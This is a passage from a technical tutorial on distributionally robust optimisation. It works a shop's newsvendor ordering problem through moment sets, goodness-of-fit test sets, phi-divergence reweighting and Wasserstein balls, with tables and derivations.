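Five records are too few for this method. A third of resamples lack the busy day, so at 80 per cent confidence $\gamma_2$ has to cover some of them, which makes it at least 5.3. The order is then at least 92 and the promised cost at least 126 a day. Classical robust optimisation gave a promised cost of 67.5 using only the range of demand, 20 to 110, so here the range is far more informative than the estimated moments.

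### Why the problem becomes a semidefinite programme

The worst case runs over infinitely many distributions, but a single quadratic function can bound it. If a quadratic lies above the cost at every possible outcome, its expectation is at least the expected cost. That expectation depends only on the mean and variance, so it is the same for every distribution in Scarf's set. For the shop's order of 68.3, let $u = \xi - 68.3$ and take

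$$q(\xi) = 36.5 + u + \frac{u^2}{36.5}.$$

$q$ exceeds the surplus cost, $-u$, by $(u+36.5)^2/36.5$ and the shortage cost, $3u$, by $(u-36.5)^2/36.5$. Neither amount can be negative, so $q$ is never below the cost, and it equals the cost at the two worst-case demands. The expectation of $q$ is 54.8, which proves the bound again.

With several outcomes, a computer searches for the quadratic $\lambda_0 + \lambda^\top\xi + \xi^\top\Lambda\xi$ with the lowest worst-case expectation. If the cost is the largest of several linear pieces, the quadratic minus each piece must be non-negative at every outcome. This looks like infinitely many conditions, but a quadratic is non-negative everywhere exactly when the matrix

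$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_0 & \lambda^\top/2\\ \lambda/2 & \Lambda\end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Each piece therefore adds one matrix condition. A problem with a linear objective and conditions of this kind is a semidefinite programme, which is convex, and standard software can solve it.

The matrices have $d+1$ rows for $d$ outcomes, however many records there are. The number of pieces can be a problem, though, because a cost summed over 20 products, each with a shortage piece and a surplus piece, has about a million pieces. *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in the DRSP* (Delage, 2015) lists efficient methods for sets that fix the support and mean, or the mean and covariance, provided the cost is convex in the decision and piecewise concave in the outcome. Adding third or higher moments generally makes the problem intractable,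 although increasingly accurate approximations exist.

Some high-dimensional problems are easier still. A portfolio's return is a weighted sum of its assets' returns. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the worst case over all distributions with a given mean vector and covariance matrix then depends only on the mean and variance of that sum. The worst-case CVaR of the loss is its mean plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. When CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes, the multiple is 3, however many assets there are.

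### What more data cannot fix

The main weakness of moment sets is that very different distributions can have the same moments. The shop's records and the two-point distribution have the same mean and standard deviation, so estimating those two figures more precisely cannot distinguish them. If the five demands are equally likely, a shop that uses the moment set still orders 68.3 even with unlimited records, whereas SAA would converge to an order of 50. The shop then pays 51.7 a day, a permanent regret of 3.7.

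Bertsimas and colleagues prove that moment sets lead to the true optimum if the cost is a quadratic function of the outcomes, as when guessing a number under squared error, because the expected cost then depends only on the first two moments. The newsvendor's cost has a kink, so it is not quadratic. In their simulations of that problem, the bound from Delage and Ye's set approached Scarf's bound instead of the true cost as data accumulated.

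### Keeping every distribution that passes a test

Bertsimas and colleagues therefore propose to test the whole distribution. A goodness-of-fit test rejects a candidate distribution if the data would be too surprising under it. At a level of 20 per cent, the test rejects the true distribution at most one time in five. Their method, Robust SAA, uses the set of all distributions that the test does not reject. This set contains the true distribution with probability at least 80 per cent, so the coverage theorem applies for any number of records.

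Any set with guaranteed coverage defines a test that rejects any distribution outside the set. Delage and Ye's set corresponds to a test of the mean and covariance alone, so it never reliably rejects a wrong distribution with the correct mean and covariance.

For a single outcome, the best-known goodness-of-fit test is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F(t)$ be a candidate distribution's probability that demand is at most $t$, and $\hat F_N(t)$ the share of the $N$ records at or below $t$. The test accepts the candidate if the two never differ by more than a threshold $Q_N$. The threshold for a given significance level is the same for every continuous distribution, and with other distributions it leads the test to reject the true one no more often than that level. For large $N$, the threshold is about $1.07/\sqrt N$ at the 20 per cent level and $1.36/\sqrt N$ at the 5 per cent level. For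 five records, it is 0.447 at the 20 per cent level.

In the worst case, as much probability as the test permits moves from demands near the order to the two ends of the range. When $Q_N$ is below $\min(b,h)/(b+h)$, Bertsimas and colleagues find the best order in closed form. It is

$$x = \frac{h}{b+h}\,\xi_{\text{lo}} + \frac{b}{b+h}\,\xi_{\text{hi}},$$

where $\xi_{\text{lo}}$ and $\xi_{\text{hi}}$ are the observations whose ranks lie about $NQ_N$ below and above SAA's. For the shop this requires a threshold below 0.25, or roughly 18 records at the 20 per cent level. With fewer records, a small linear programme gives the order.

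The table shows the results at the 20 per cent level if demand is known to lie between 20 and 110. The five recorded demands are equally likely and each makes up exactly a fifth of the records. The last row shows Scarf's rule with the correct moments.

| Records | Threshold | Order | Promised cost | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.447 | 90 | 66.5 | 56.0 |
| 100 | 0.107 | 95 | 60.2 | 57.0 |
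| 1,000 | 0.034 | 50 | 55.1 | 48.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 50 | 50.2 | 48.0 |
| Scarf's rule | – | 68.3 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

With five records, the test excludes so little that the promise is only 1 below the 67.5 of classical robust optimisation. With 100, the test still allows busy days to make up as much as 30.7 per cent of the total. Above 25 per cent, an order of 50 no longer covers enough days, so the shop orders 95. At around 460 records, the test can rule out a share above 25 per cent, and the order drops to 50 and stays there. The drop is sudden because demand can't fall between 50 and 110. On this distribution, the test-based order costs more than Scarf's until there are several hundred records, and less after that.

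The assumed range of demand also matters a lot in small samples. If the shop allowed for anything from 0 to 200 customers, the order from five records would rise from 90 to 157.5 and the promised cost to 142.9. With no upper limit, the promised cost would be infinite for every order, because the test always allows some probability on arbitrarily high demand. Bertsimas and colleagues solve this by also requiring the mean to be close to the sample mean. In their experiments they use a level of 15 per cent for the main test and 5 per cent for the mean, which keeps the total at 20 per cent.

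Bertsimas and colleagues tried Robust SAA on a newsvendor whose shortages cost 19 times as much as surpluses. With 100 records from a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 250, SAA's estimated cost was below the best attainable cost 65 per cent of the time. The Robust SAA bound held with the intended probability and approached the true optimum as the data grew. Up to about 1,000 records, its orders also varied much less between samples than SAA's. Its average out-of-sample cost in small and moderate samples was only comparable to SAA's, so its advantages were a reliable budget and steadier orders. Other one-dimensional statistical tests gave similar results, and Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing whichever makes the optimisation simplest. They used Kolmogorov-Smirnov here because it leads to a linear programme.

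### Several outcomes at once

With several products, the shop can test each product's demand separately and divide the significance level among the tests. With three products and a total level of 20 per cent, each test uses 6.67 per cent. The thresholds grow slowly as products are added: with 100 products, each tested at 0.2 per cent, the constant rises only from 1.07 to about 1.86. If the total cost is the sum of the products' separate costs, the worst-case problem also splits into a small one for each product, and the method approaches the true optimum as data accumulate.

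Separate tests ignore how the demands move together. Suppose two products draw on the same stock, and each sells either 0 or 100 units a day with equal probability. If they never sell on the same day, total demand is always 100. If they always sell on the same days, it is either 0 or 200. Separate tests accept both possibilities no matter how many records there are, although the two require very different stock levels.

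To cover such cases, Bertsimas and colleagues designed a test of the joint distribution. For any weights $a$ and any number $c$, it compares the candidate's expected value of $\max(a^\top\xi - c,\,0)$ with the sample average. This is the expected shortage when a stock of $c$ must meet a weighted total of the demands. The test rejects a candidate if its expected shortage is too far above the sample's for some $a$ and $c$, or if its expected sum of squared outcomes is too far below the sample's. Together, these comparisons can distinguish any two distributions with finite variances. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the resulting decisions approach the true optimum when outcomes are bounded, but they leave the unbounded case open.

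The drawback is computing time. If the loss function is the largest of $K$ pieces, each concave in the outcomes, the reformulated problem has $2^K-1$ groups of variables, with one variable per record in each group. Minimising a portfolio's CVaR needs only two pieces, so the problem has three groups and is an ordinary linear programme. With ten pieces and 1,000 records, it has more than a million variables.

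## Sets made by reweighting the observations

An ambiguity set can also keep the recorded outcomes and vary only their probabilities. SAA gives each of the $N$ observations a weight of $1/N$. The opponent can choose other weights $p_1,\dots,p_N$, as long as they stay close enough to equal. For a fixed decision, the opponent needs to know only what that decision costs under each of the $N$ observations, so it makes no difference whether an outcome describes one product or a hundred.

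A phi-divergence measures how far the weights are from equal. It applies a convex function $\phi$, with $\phi(1)=0$, to the factor $t_i = Np_i$ by which each weight has changed, and averages the results. The set of radius $r$ contains all weights with

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(Np_i) \le r, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^N p_i = 1, \qquad p_i \ge 0.$$

The choice of $\phi$ determines which changes use up the radius fastest.

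| Measure | $\phi(t)$ |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ |
| Kullback-Leibler | $t\log t - t + 1$ |
| Burg entropy | $-\log t + t - 1$ |
| Total variation | $\lvert t-1\rvert$ |
| Cap on the weights | 0 if $t \le 1/\alpha$, infinite otherwise |

The last row gives conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) for the worst share $\alpha$ of the observations. No weight may exceed $1/(\alpha N)$, so the opponent puts that much on each of the most expensive observations. With five observations and $\alpha = 0.4$, the two worst days each get half the weight, which gives the CVaR of 105 calculated earlier for an order of 50.

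### The spread of the cost as a penalty

For the chi-squared measure, the worst case has a simple formula. Let $h_i$ be the decision's cost on observation $i$, $\bar h$ the average of these costs and $s$ their standard deviation, dividing by $N$. Write $u_i = p_i - 1/N$ for the change in each weight. The changes sum to zero, so the expected cost under the new weights is

$$\sum_i p_i h_i = \bar h + \sum_i u_i (h_i - \bar h).$$

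The radius limits $\sum_i u_i^2$ to $r/N$, and $\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2$ equals $Ns^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the square root of the product of these two numbers, so

$$\max_p \sum_i p_i h_i \;\le\; \bar h + \sqrt{r}\,s.$$

The two sides are equal if the opponent can make the changes proportional to the deviations:

$$p_i = \frac1N\left(1 + \sqrt r\,\frac{h_i-\bar h}{s}\right).$$

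These weights sum to one and use the whole radius. The only possible problem is a negative weight, which can occur when an observation's $h_i$ is far below $\bar h$. The formula is therefore exact if $\sqrt r\,(\bar h - h_i) \le s$ for every observation, and otherwise it is only an upper bound.

Suppose the shop uses a radius of 0.25, so that $\sum_i N(p_i-1/N)^2$ may be at most 0.25. The worst case is then the average cost plus half the standard deviation. For an order $x$ between 50 and 110 this comes to

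$$38 + 0.2x + 0.5\sqrt{100 + 0.16\,(365-4x)^2}.$$

The 100 under the root comes from differences among the four ordinary days, and the other term comes from the gap between the busy day and the average ordinary day. At SAA's order of 50, the standard deviation of the cost is 66.8 and the worst-case cost is 81.4. The formula is lowest at an order of about 89.6, where the standard deviation is only 10.3, the average cost is 55.9 and the worst-case cost is 61.1.

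| Demand | Cost of ordering 89.6 | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.6 | 20% | 33.3% |
| 30 | 59.6 | 20% | 23.6% |
| 40 | 49.6 | 20% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 39.6 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 110 | 61.1 | 20% | 25.0% |

The quietest day gets the most weight because its 69.6 leftover units now make it the most expensive. The busy day gets exactly 25 per cent, the weight at which stocking one more unit saves as much as it costs on average. If the five demands are in fact equally likely, the robust order costs 7.9 a day more than an order of 50.

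The shop's order is sensitive to the radius only when the radius is small. It stays at 50 up to a radius of about 0.016, then reaches 79.4 at 0.02 and 87.0 at 0.05. Above about 0.41, the formula is no longer exact because it would give a negative weight to the day with a demand of 50. From about 2.1 upwards, the set includes weights of 75 per cent on the quietest day and 25 per cent on the busiest, and the result is the same as in classical robust optimisation, with an order of 87.5 and a promise of 67.5.

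One could instead minimise the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, without an ambiguity set. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, explain that this is harder because the standard deviation is generally not a convex function of the decision, even if the cost is, so an optimiser can get stuck at a decision that is only locally best. The shop's standard deviation rises from 10 at an order of 91.25 to 31.6 at 110 and then stays there, because every further unit adds 1 to the cost of all five days. A convex curve cannot rise and then go flat. The worst case over a set of weights is convex if the cost is, because the maximum of convex functions is convex.

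The two methods differ only when a weight would become negative, and in that case the robust version is more sensible. Suppose one decision costs 0 on one day and 10 on another, and a second decision costs 10 on both. The first never costs more, yet the average plus twice the standard deviation is 15 for the first and 10 for the second, so this criterion prefers the second. With non-negative weights, the worst case for the first decision cannot exceed 10.

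### Turning the worst case into a minimisation

Most phi-divergences have no formula this simple, but a minimisation over at most two extra variables can always replace the opponent's maximisation. The whole problem then becomes a single minimisation, which standard software handles more easily than a maximum inside a minimum.

Take a fixed decision and write the opponent's problem in terms of the factors $t_i = Np_i$. Attach a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the limit on the divergence and a multiplier $\mu$ to the requirement that the weights sum to one. This gives the Lagrangian

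$$\lambda r + \mu + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big[t_i(h_i-\mu) - \lambda\phi(t_i)\big].$$

For any weights in the set, this is at least the expected cost, because the Lagrangian adds only $\lambda$ times the unused part of the radius. Each $t_i$ appears in its own bracket, so the opponent can now choose every factor separately. Let

$$\phi^*_\lambda(y) = \max_{t\ge0}\,\{ty - \lambda\phi(t)\}$$

be the largest value of a bracket. Each choice of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ then gives an upper bound on the worst case. For a positive radius, convex duality guarantees that the lowest of these bounds equals it:

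$$\max_p \sum_i p_ih_i \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\mu}\; \lambda r + \mu + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \phi^*_\lambda(h_i-\mu).$$

The shop can minimise the right-hand side over its order, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ together. If the cost is convex in the decision, the combined problem is convex too.

For some measures, one of the extra variables drops out. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best $\mu$ has a formula, which leaves

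$$\min_{\lambda>0}\; \lambda r + \lambda\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{h_i/\lambda}\right),$$

and the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{h_i/\lambda}$. With a cap on the weights, $\lambda$ disappears and the dual is

$$\min_\mu\; \mu + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N\max(h_i-\mu,\,0),$$

which is a linear programme if the cost consists of straight lines, as the shop's does. Total variation needs no dual to understand. The opponent moves a probability of $r/2$ from the cheapest observations to the most expensive one.

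The next table shows each measure applied to the shop's records, assuming demand lies between 20 and 110. The Kullback-Leibler and Burg radii are half the chi-squared radius because their $\phi$ is close to $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ when $t$ is near 1. The other two settings are only illustrations.

| Set | Order | Promised cost | Weights on 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 50 | 48 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
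| Chi-squared, 0.25 | 89.6 | 61.1 | 33, 24, 14, 4, 25 |
| Kullback-Leibler, 0.125 | 89.1 | 60.9 | 35, 21, 12, 7, 25 |
| Burg entropy, 0.125 | 88.6 | 60.7 | 36, 18, 12, 9, 25 |
| Total variation, 0.2 | 87.5 | 58.5 | 25, 20, 20, 10, 25 |
| Worst 60% of days | 92.5 | 62.5 | 33, 33, 8, 0, 25 |

The first three robust orders differ by only one unit, so the choice among these measures hardly affects this shop when the radii are moderate and demand is bounded. The choice matters much more for rare outcomes.

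### What the variance penalty guarantees

Duchi and Namkoong study the chi-squared set for costs between 0 and a known maximum $M$. They write the radius as $2\rho/N$ in the scale used here, so it shrinks as data accumulate, and $\rho$ sets the level of confidence. Their first guarantee concerns the promise. With high probability, the out-of-sample cost of the robust decision exceeds the promised cost by no more than a constant times $M\rho/N$. Their second concerns the decision. Again with high probability,

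$$f(\hat x) \;\le\; \min_x\left\{f(x) + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}[h(x,\xi)]}\right\} + \frac{CM\rho}{N},$$

where $f$ is the true expected cost and $C$ is a constant. The robust decision therefore does almost as well as the best compromise between a low expected cost and a low variance, even though nobody knows either of them.

The square-root term normally shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. But if some decision has a nearly optimal expected cost and its cost has very small variance, that term is negligible and the regret falls like $\rho/N$. A typical bound for SAA has $M$ times the expected cost in place of the variance, so the robust bound is tighter when the best decision's cost varies little but is not small on average.

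A tighter bound does not prove a lower regret. Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem, which they admit is somewhat contrived, in which the robust method's regret falls like $\log N/N$ and SAA's only like $1/\sqrt N$. In the smooth problems considered earlier, SAA's regret already falls like $1/N$. For these, they find that the robust decision asymptotically has the same variance as SAA's but also a bias proportional to $\sqrt{\rho/N}$, which agrees with Lam's finding that robustness cannot beat SAA to leading order. The shop does not meet the condition for the faster rate, since the cost of its best order has a standard deviation of 66.8.

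The theorem's constants are also too large for small samples. One version requires $\rho$ to be at least $9\log 12$, or about 22, and includes a remainder of $11M\rho/N$. With 1,000 observations, that remainder alone is a quarter of the highest possible cost. The shop's radius of 0.25 with five records corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.6, so the theorem does not apply to it. Experiments provide better evidence for moderate samples. In classification problems, Duchi and Namkoong found that the penalty improved predictions for rare classes while making those for common classes slightly worse. Researchers have since pursued the same effect in neural networks.

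### The least cautious promise

The theorem by Van Parys and colleagues gives a different reason for reweighting. Among methods whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$, a Kullback-Leibler (or relative-entropy) set promises the lowest cost. The divergence is not symmetric, and the theorem holds for only one direction. If outcome $i$ makes up a share $\hat p_i$ of the records, the optimal set contains every distribution $p$ with

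$$\sum_i \hat p_i\log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i} \;\le\; r.$$

The empirical distribution is the first argument of this divergence, which on the recorded outcomes is the Burg entropy. The more common Kullback-Leibler set uses the empirical distribution as the second argument, as in $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/\hat p_i)$.

The direction of the divergence matters, for example, when a shop's records contain no busy day. If busy days have probability $p$, the probability of seeing none in $N$ days is $(1-p)^N$, which is at least $e^{-rN}$ when $p$ is no more than $1-e^{-r}$. To keep the probability of disappointment below $e^{-rN}$, a method must therefore allow for all such values of $p$, and the Burg set contains exactly these. The Kullback-Leibler set in the common direction contains only $p=0$, because $p\log(p/0)$ is infinite for any positive $p$.

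The general proof has the same structure. By Sanov's theorem, from the theory of large deviations, the probability that the records look like $\hat p$ when the truth is $p$ falls roughly like $e^{-dN}$, where $d$ is the relative entropy between them. If the truth lies in the set, the worst case covers it, so disappointment requires records at a distance of more than $r$ from the truth. The probability of such records is below roughly $e^{-rN}$. Conversely, suppose another method predicts a lower cost than this worst case for some records $\hat p$. Then the expected cost under some distribution at a distance $r' < r$ from $\hat p$ exceeds that prediction. If that distribution is the truth, records like $\hat p$ lead to disappointment and occur with a probability of about $e^{-r'N}$, which is higher than the permitted $e^{-rN}$.

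The required rate directly determines the radius of this set, unlike that of a confidence set. For small radii, the promise exceeds the average cost by about $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation, so the excess again acts as a variance penalty. The theorem assumes finitely many possible outcomes. If there are $d$, the probability of disappointment is at most $(N+1)^d e^{-rN}$ for every $N$. For the shop's five possible demands and $r = 0.125$, this bound is below 5 per cent only with at least 245 records.

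A fixed radius distorts the decision however much data the shop collects. Suppose the shop has unlimited records and each demand makes up a fifth of them. At $r = 0.125$ it still orders 88.6 and promises a cost of 60.7, although an order of 50 would cost 48. The promised cost is therefore not a consistent estimate, meaning one that approaches the true value as data accumulate.

Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) prove in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* that letting the method depend on $N$ cannot avoid this defect. If the probability of disappointment must fall exponentially with $N$, the fixed set remains optimal, so no method can meet that requirement and also be consistent. If it must fall faster than exponentially, the best method ignores the data and guards against every outcome.

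Their repair is to ask for less. Let the probability of disappointment fall like $e^{-a_N}$, where $a_N$ grows without limit but more slowly than $N$. The least cautious method then promises

$$\bar h + \sqrt{\frac{2a_N}{N}}\;s,$$

which comes from a chi-squared set with the shrinking radius $2a_N/N$. This promise is consistent. If the shop wants disappointment to become rare roughly like $1/N^2$, it sets $a_N = 2\log N$ and the radius is $4\log N/N$. With equal shares of the five demands, the order returns to 50 after about 1,900 records, and with 10,000 the promise is 52.1.

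Bennouna and Van Parys also work with finitely many outcomes, and their theorem likewise compares promised costs, not regret.

### Outcomes that never appeared in the records

The chi-squared and common Kullback-Leibler sets contain only distributions on the recorded outcomes. The shop's set allows demands of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110, but not 45 or 111. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that such a set around discrete data contains no continuous distribution. If true demand is continuous, the set contains the true distribution with probability zero, whatever the radius, so the two-line coverage proof provides no guarantee.

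Grouping the outcomes into ranges helps only in part, since a range with no records still gets zero probability.

The guarantee can hold even if the set doesn't contain the true distribution, as it does for the sets that Lam discusses. It requires only that the worst-case cost be at least as large as the true expected cost. For an order fixed in advance, the central limit theorem implies that the average cost on the records differs from the true expected cost by a roughly normal error with standard deviation $s/\sqrt N$. The worst-case cost over the chi-squared set exceeds the average by $\sqrt r\,s$. With $r = 2.71/N$, this is 1.645 standard errors, which is enough about 95 per cent of the time in large samples, whether or not demand can be 45. This reasoning leads to the chi-squared quantiles that many authors use to choose the radius.

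Since the shop uses the same data to choose its order, the argument has to hold for all orders at once. As Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) note in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, this usually requires conditions on the complexity of the family of cost functions. The restriction is mild for the shop, because a newsvendor's costs change gradually with the order, but it can be serious for a model with thousands of parameters.

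The reply fails when the records lack the outcomes that account for much of the cost. For an order of 50, a radius of 0.25 and five records, the normal approximation suggests that the promise holds for 87 per cent of samples. If the five possible demands are equally likely, it holds only when the sample contains a busy day, which happens 67 per cent of the time. A larger radius cannot help, because without a busy day all the recorded demands lie between 20 and 50. No reweighting of those demands can raise the robust promise above 22.5, while the true cost of every possible order is at least 48.

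More records solve this problem, but the number needed depends on how rare the event is. If one day in five is busy, 14 records bring the chance of missing a busy day below 5 per cent. For an event that happens one day in a hundred, reaching the same threshold takes 299 records.

The Burg set, which comes from the theorem by Van Parys and colleagues, allows for unseen outcomes, so it avoids this failure if the user can specify the worst possible outcome. Suppose demand could be as high as 200. With this set at a radius of 0.125, the shop's order rises from 88.6 to about 108 and the promised cost from 60.7 to 86.6. The common Kullback-Leibler set gives the same order as before. But the Burg set allows a probability of up to $1-e^{-r}$, or 11.8 per cent here, on any unseen outcome, however extreme. Chan and colleagues observe that the promised cost is therefore infinite if the cost has no upper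 limit.

### How many records a worst case needs

Some users want a fixed amount of robustness, for instance because future demand may differ from past demand. They want to know the worst expected cost over a set of fixed radius around the *true* distribution, and they estimate it using a set around the empirical distribution. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, calculates how many observations this estimate requires.

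Estimating an ordinary average of costs between $-B$ and $B$ to within $\epsilon$ takes about $(B/\epsilon)^2$ observations, whatever the distribution. For a worst-case average, the number depends on how fast $\phi(t)/t$ grows for large $t$, which determines how much the opponent can inflate the probability of a very rare outcome. The third column below shows the highest probability each set allows for an event whose true probability is 0.01 per cent.

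| Measure | Radius | Inflated probability | Observations needed for error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 60% | – | 0.017% | about $(B/\epsilon)^2/\alpha$ |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | 0.51% | about $(B/\epsilon)^2$ |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.125 | 2.7% | exponential in $rB/\epsilon$ |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 10.0% | no limit valid for all distributions |
| Burg entropy | 0.125 | 11.8% | no limit valid for all distributions |

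(The counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

When the set is defined by total variation, the estimated worst case can be far too low. Suppose a cost of 1 arises only if the rare event happens. The true worst-case expected cost is 0.1001, because the opponent can add 0.1 to the event's probability of 0.0001. But there is a 61 per cent chance that the event does not appear in 5,000 observations. Every distribution in the estimated set then gives it zero probability, so the estimated worst case is zero. For any sample size, the same failure occurs if the event is rare enough, and Li proves that no other estimation method avoids this problem.

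The Kullback-Leibler result is less absolute but still discouraging. Li's upper bound on the sample size is about $(B/\epsilon)^2e^{4rB/\epsilon}$, and the matching lower bound is also exponential. At a radius of 0.125, tightening the tolerated error from 10 to 5 per cent of $B$ raises the exponential factor in the upper bound from 148 to about 22,000. Apart from constants and logarithms, the chi-squared set needs no more data than an ordinary average, which is a practical reason to prefer it when the radius is fixed.

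Total variation and the Burg entropy run into difficulty because the set allows only outcomes that are possible under the true distribution. If the set may also put probability on any other outcome, the number of observations needed no longer depends on the distribution. The user must then specify the worst outcome in advance, as the shop did with a demand of 200. Li's results also cover only the cost of a fixed decision and leave the choice of the best decision open.

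Another weakness, which does not depend on sample size, is that phi-divergences compare the probabilities of each outcome separately and ignore how close one outcome is to another. The total variation is 0.4 whether the shop replaces its recorded demand of 50 with 51 or with 500. Gao and Kleywegt give an example with photographs, which they represent by the distribution of grey levels. A low-contrast copy of a picture has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 5.05 from the original but only 2.33 from a version so dark that the details disappear. Any set around the copy that is large enough to include the original must therefore also include the dark version.

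## Sets made by moving the observations

Unlike a measure that treats 51 and 500 alike, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability moves. For each way of turning one distribution into another, we can multiply each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves and add up the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such total. Moving the shop's fifth of probability from 50 customers to 51 contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the total, while moving it to 500 contributes 0.2 × 450 = 90.

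### The cheapest transport plan

Suppose the shop compares its records with a forecast of 30 customers on 50 per cent of days, 60 on 30 per cent and 110 on 20 per cent. A transport plan lists how much probability moves from each recorded demand to each forecast demand. The optimal plan is as follows.

| Recorded demand | Forecast demand | Probability moved | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
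| 20 | 30 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 110 | 110 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 7, so the distance is 7 customers. Moving all of the 40s to 60 and half of the 50s to 30 would also produce the forecast, but the total would be 9.

In general, let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the probability that goes from observation $\xi_i$ to outcome $\zeta_j$ of a distribution $Q$ with probabilities $q_j$. The distance is the optimal value of a linear programme:

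$$W(\hat P_N, Q) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|\xi_i-\zeta_j\|, \qquad \sum_j\gamma_{ij} = \frac1N, \quad \sum_i\gamma_{ij} = q_j.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the length of a move, which for a single product is the difference in the number of customers. If $Q$ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

A single function is enough to prove that no plan costs less than 7. It equals 0, 10, 0, 10, 20 and 20 at demands of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 110, with straight lines in between. The function never changes by more than 1 per customer, so a plan that costs $c$ can raise its average by at most $c$. Its average is 8 under the records and 15 under the forecast, so every plan costs at least 7. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, there is always a function of this kind that gives a bound equal to the lowest possible cost.

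The ambiguity set contains every distribution on the allowed outcomes $\Xi$ within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the records:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{Q \text{ on } \Xi : W(\hat P_N, Q) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

This set is a Wasserstein ball. For the shop, a ball of radius 5 includes the distribution that spreads each recorded demand evenly from 10 customers below it to 10 above, because the average distance moved is 5. The set therefore contains continuous distributions, so the two-line coverage proof can apply even if demand can take any value. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that the ball also resembles the sets built from statistical tests, with the Wasserstein distance as the test statistic and the radius as the threshold.

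### Putting a price on movement

For a fixed order, the opponent now has to decide where to send the probability at each observation, subject to a total transport budget of $\varepsilon$. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution over which the opponent spreads observation $i$. The problem is

$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_N}\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[h(x,\xi)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\|\xi-\xi_i\| \le \varepsilon.$$

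We can replace the budget $\varepsilon$ with a penalty of $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of transport and add $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the opponent's total. Any choice within the budget incurs a penalty of at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, so its total is at least its expected cost. The opponent's maximum total under the penalty is therefore an upper bound on the worst case within the budget.

The price also separates the observations from each other. For each one, the opponent gets the average of $h(x,\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|$ over its destinations, and no average beats sending everything to the best destination. Choosing the price that makes the bound as low as possible gives the dual:

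$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)] = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda\varepsilon + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\,\sup_{\xi\in\Xi}\big\{h(x,\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|\big\}.$$

The argument so far proves only that the left side is no larger than the right. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove equality when the allowed outcomes form a closed, convex set and the cost is the largest of finitely many concave functions of the outcome. Gao and Kleywegt prove it for a much wider class of costs and for balls around distributions other than the empirical one. They use the optimal price to construct distributions in the ball whose expected cost is arbitrarily close to the worst case.

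Their construction also shows that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most $N+1$ outcomes. Each observation moves as a whole to a single point, except for one that may split in two. With an order of 50, a radius of 5 and demand between 20 and 110, the worst case moves probability from a demand of 50 to a demand of 110, which raises the cost from 0 to 180 over a distance of 60. The radius allows a probability of 5/60, or 8.3 per cent, to move that far. Busy days then make up 28.3 per cent of the total, and the expected cost rises from 48 to 63.

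### The reduction to a linear programme

The dual still contains a maximisation over all outcomes for every observation. For the shop this is easy. Its cost is convex in demand, so the opponent either leaves a record where it is or moves it to an end of the range. With demand between 20 and 110, the whole problem becomes

$$\min_{x,\,\lambda\ge0,\,s}\;\lambda\varepsilon+\frac15\sum_{i=1}^5 s_i$$

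where $x$ lies between 20 and 110 and each $s_i$ must satisfy

$$s_i \ge x-\xi_i, \qquad s_i \ge 3(\xi_i-x),$$
$$s_i \ge (x-20)-\lambda(\xi_i-20), \qquad s_i \ge 3(110-x)-\lambda(110-\xi_i).$$

This is a linear programme with seven unknowns. The first two conditions cover a record that does not move, and the other two cover moves to 20 and to 110.

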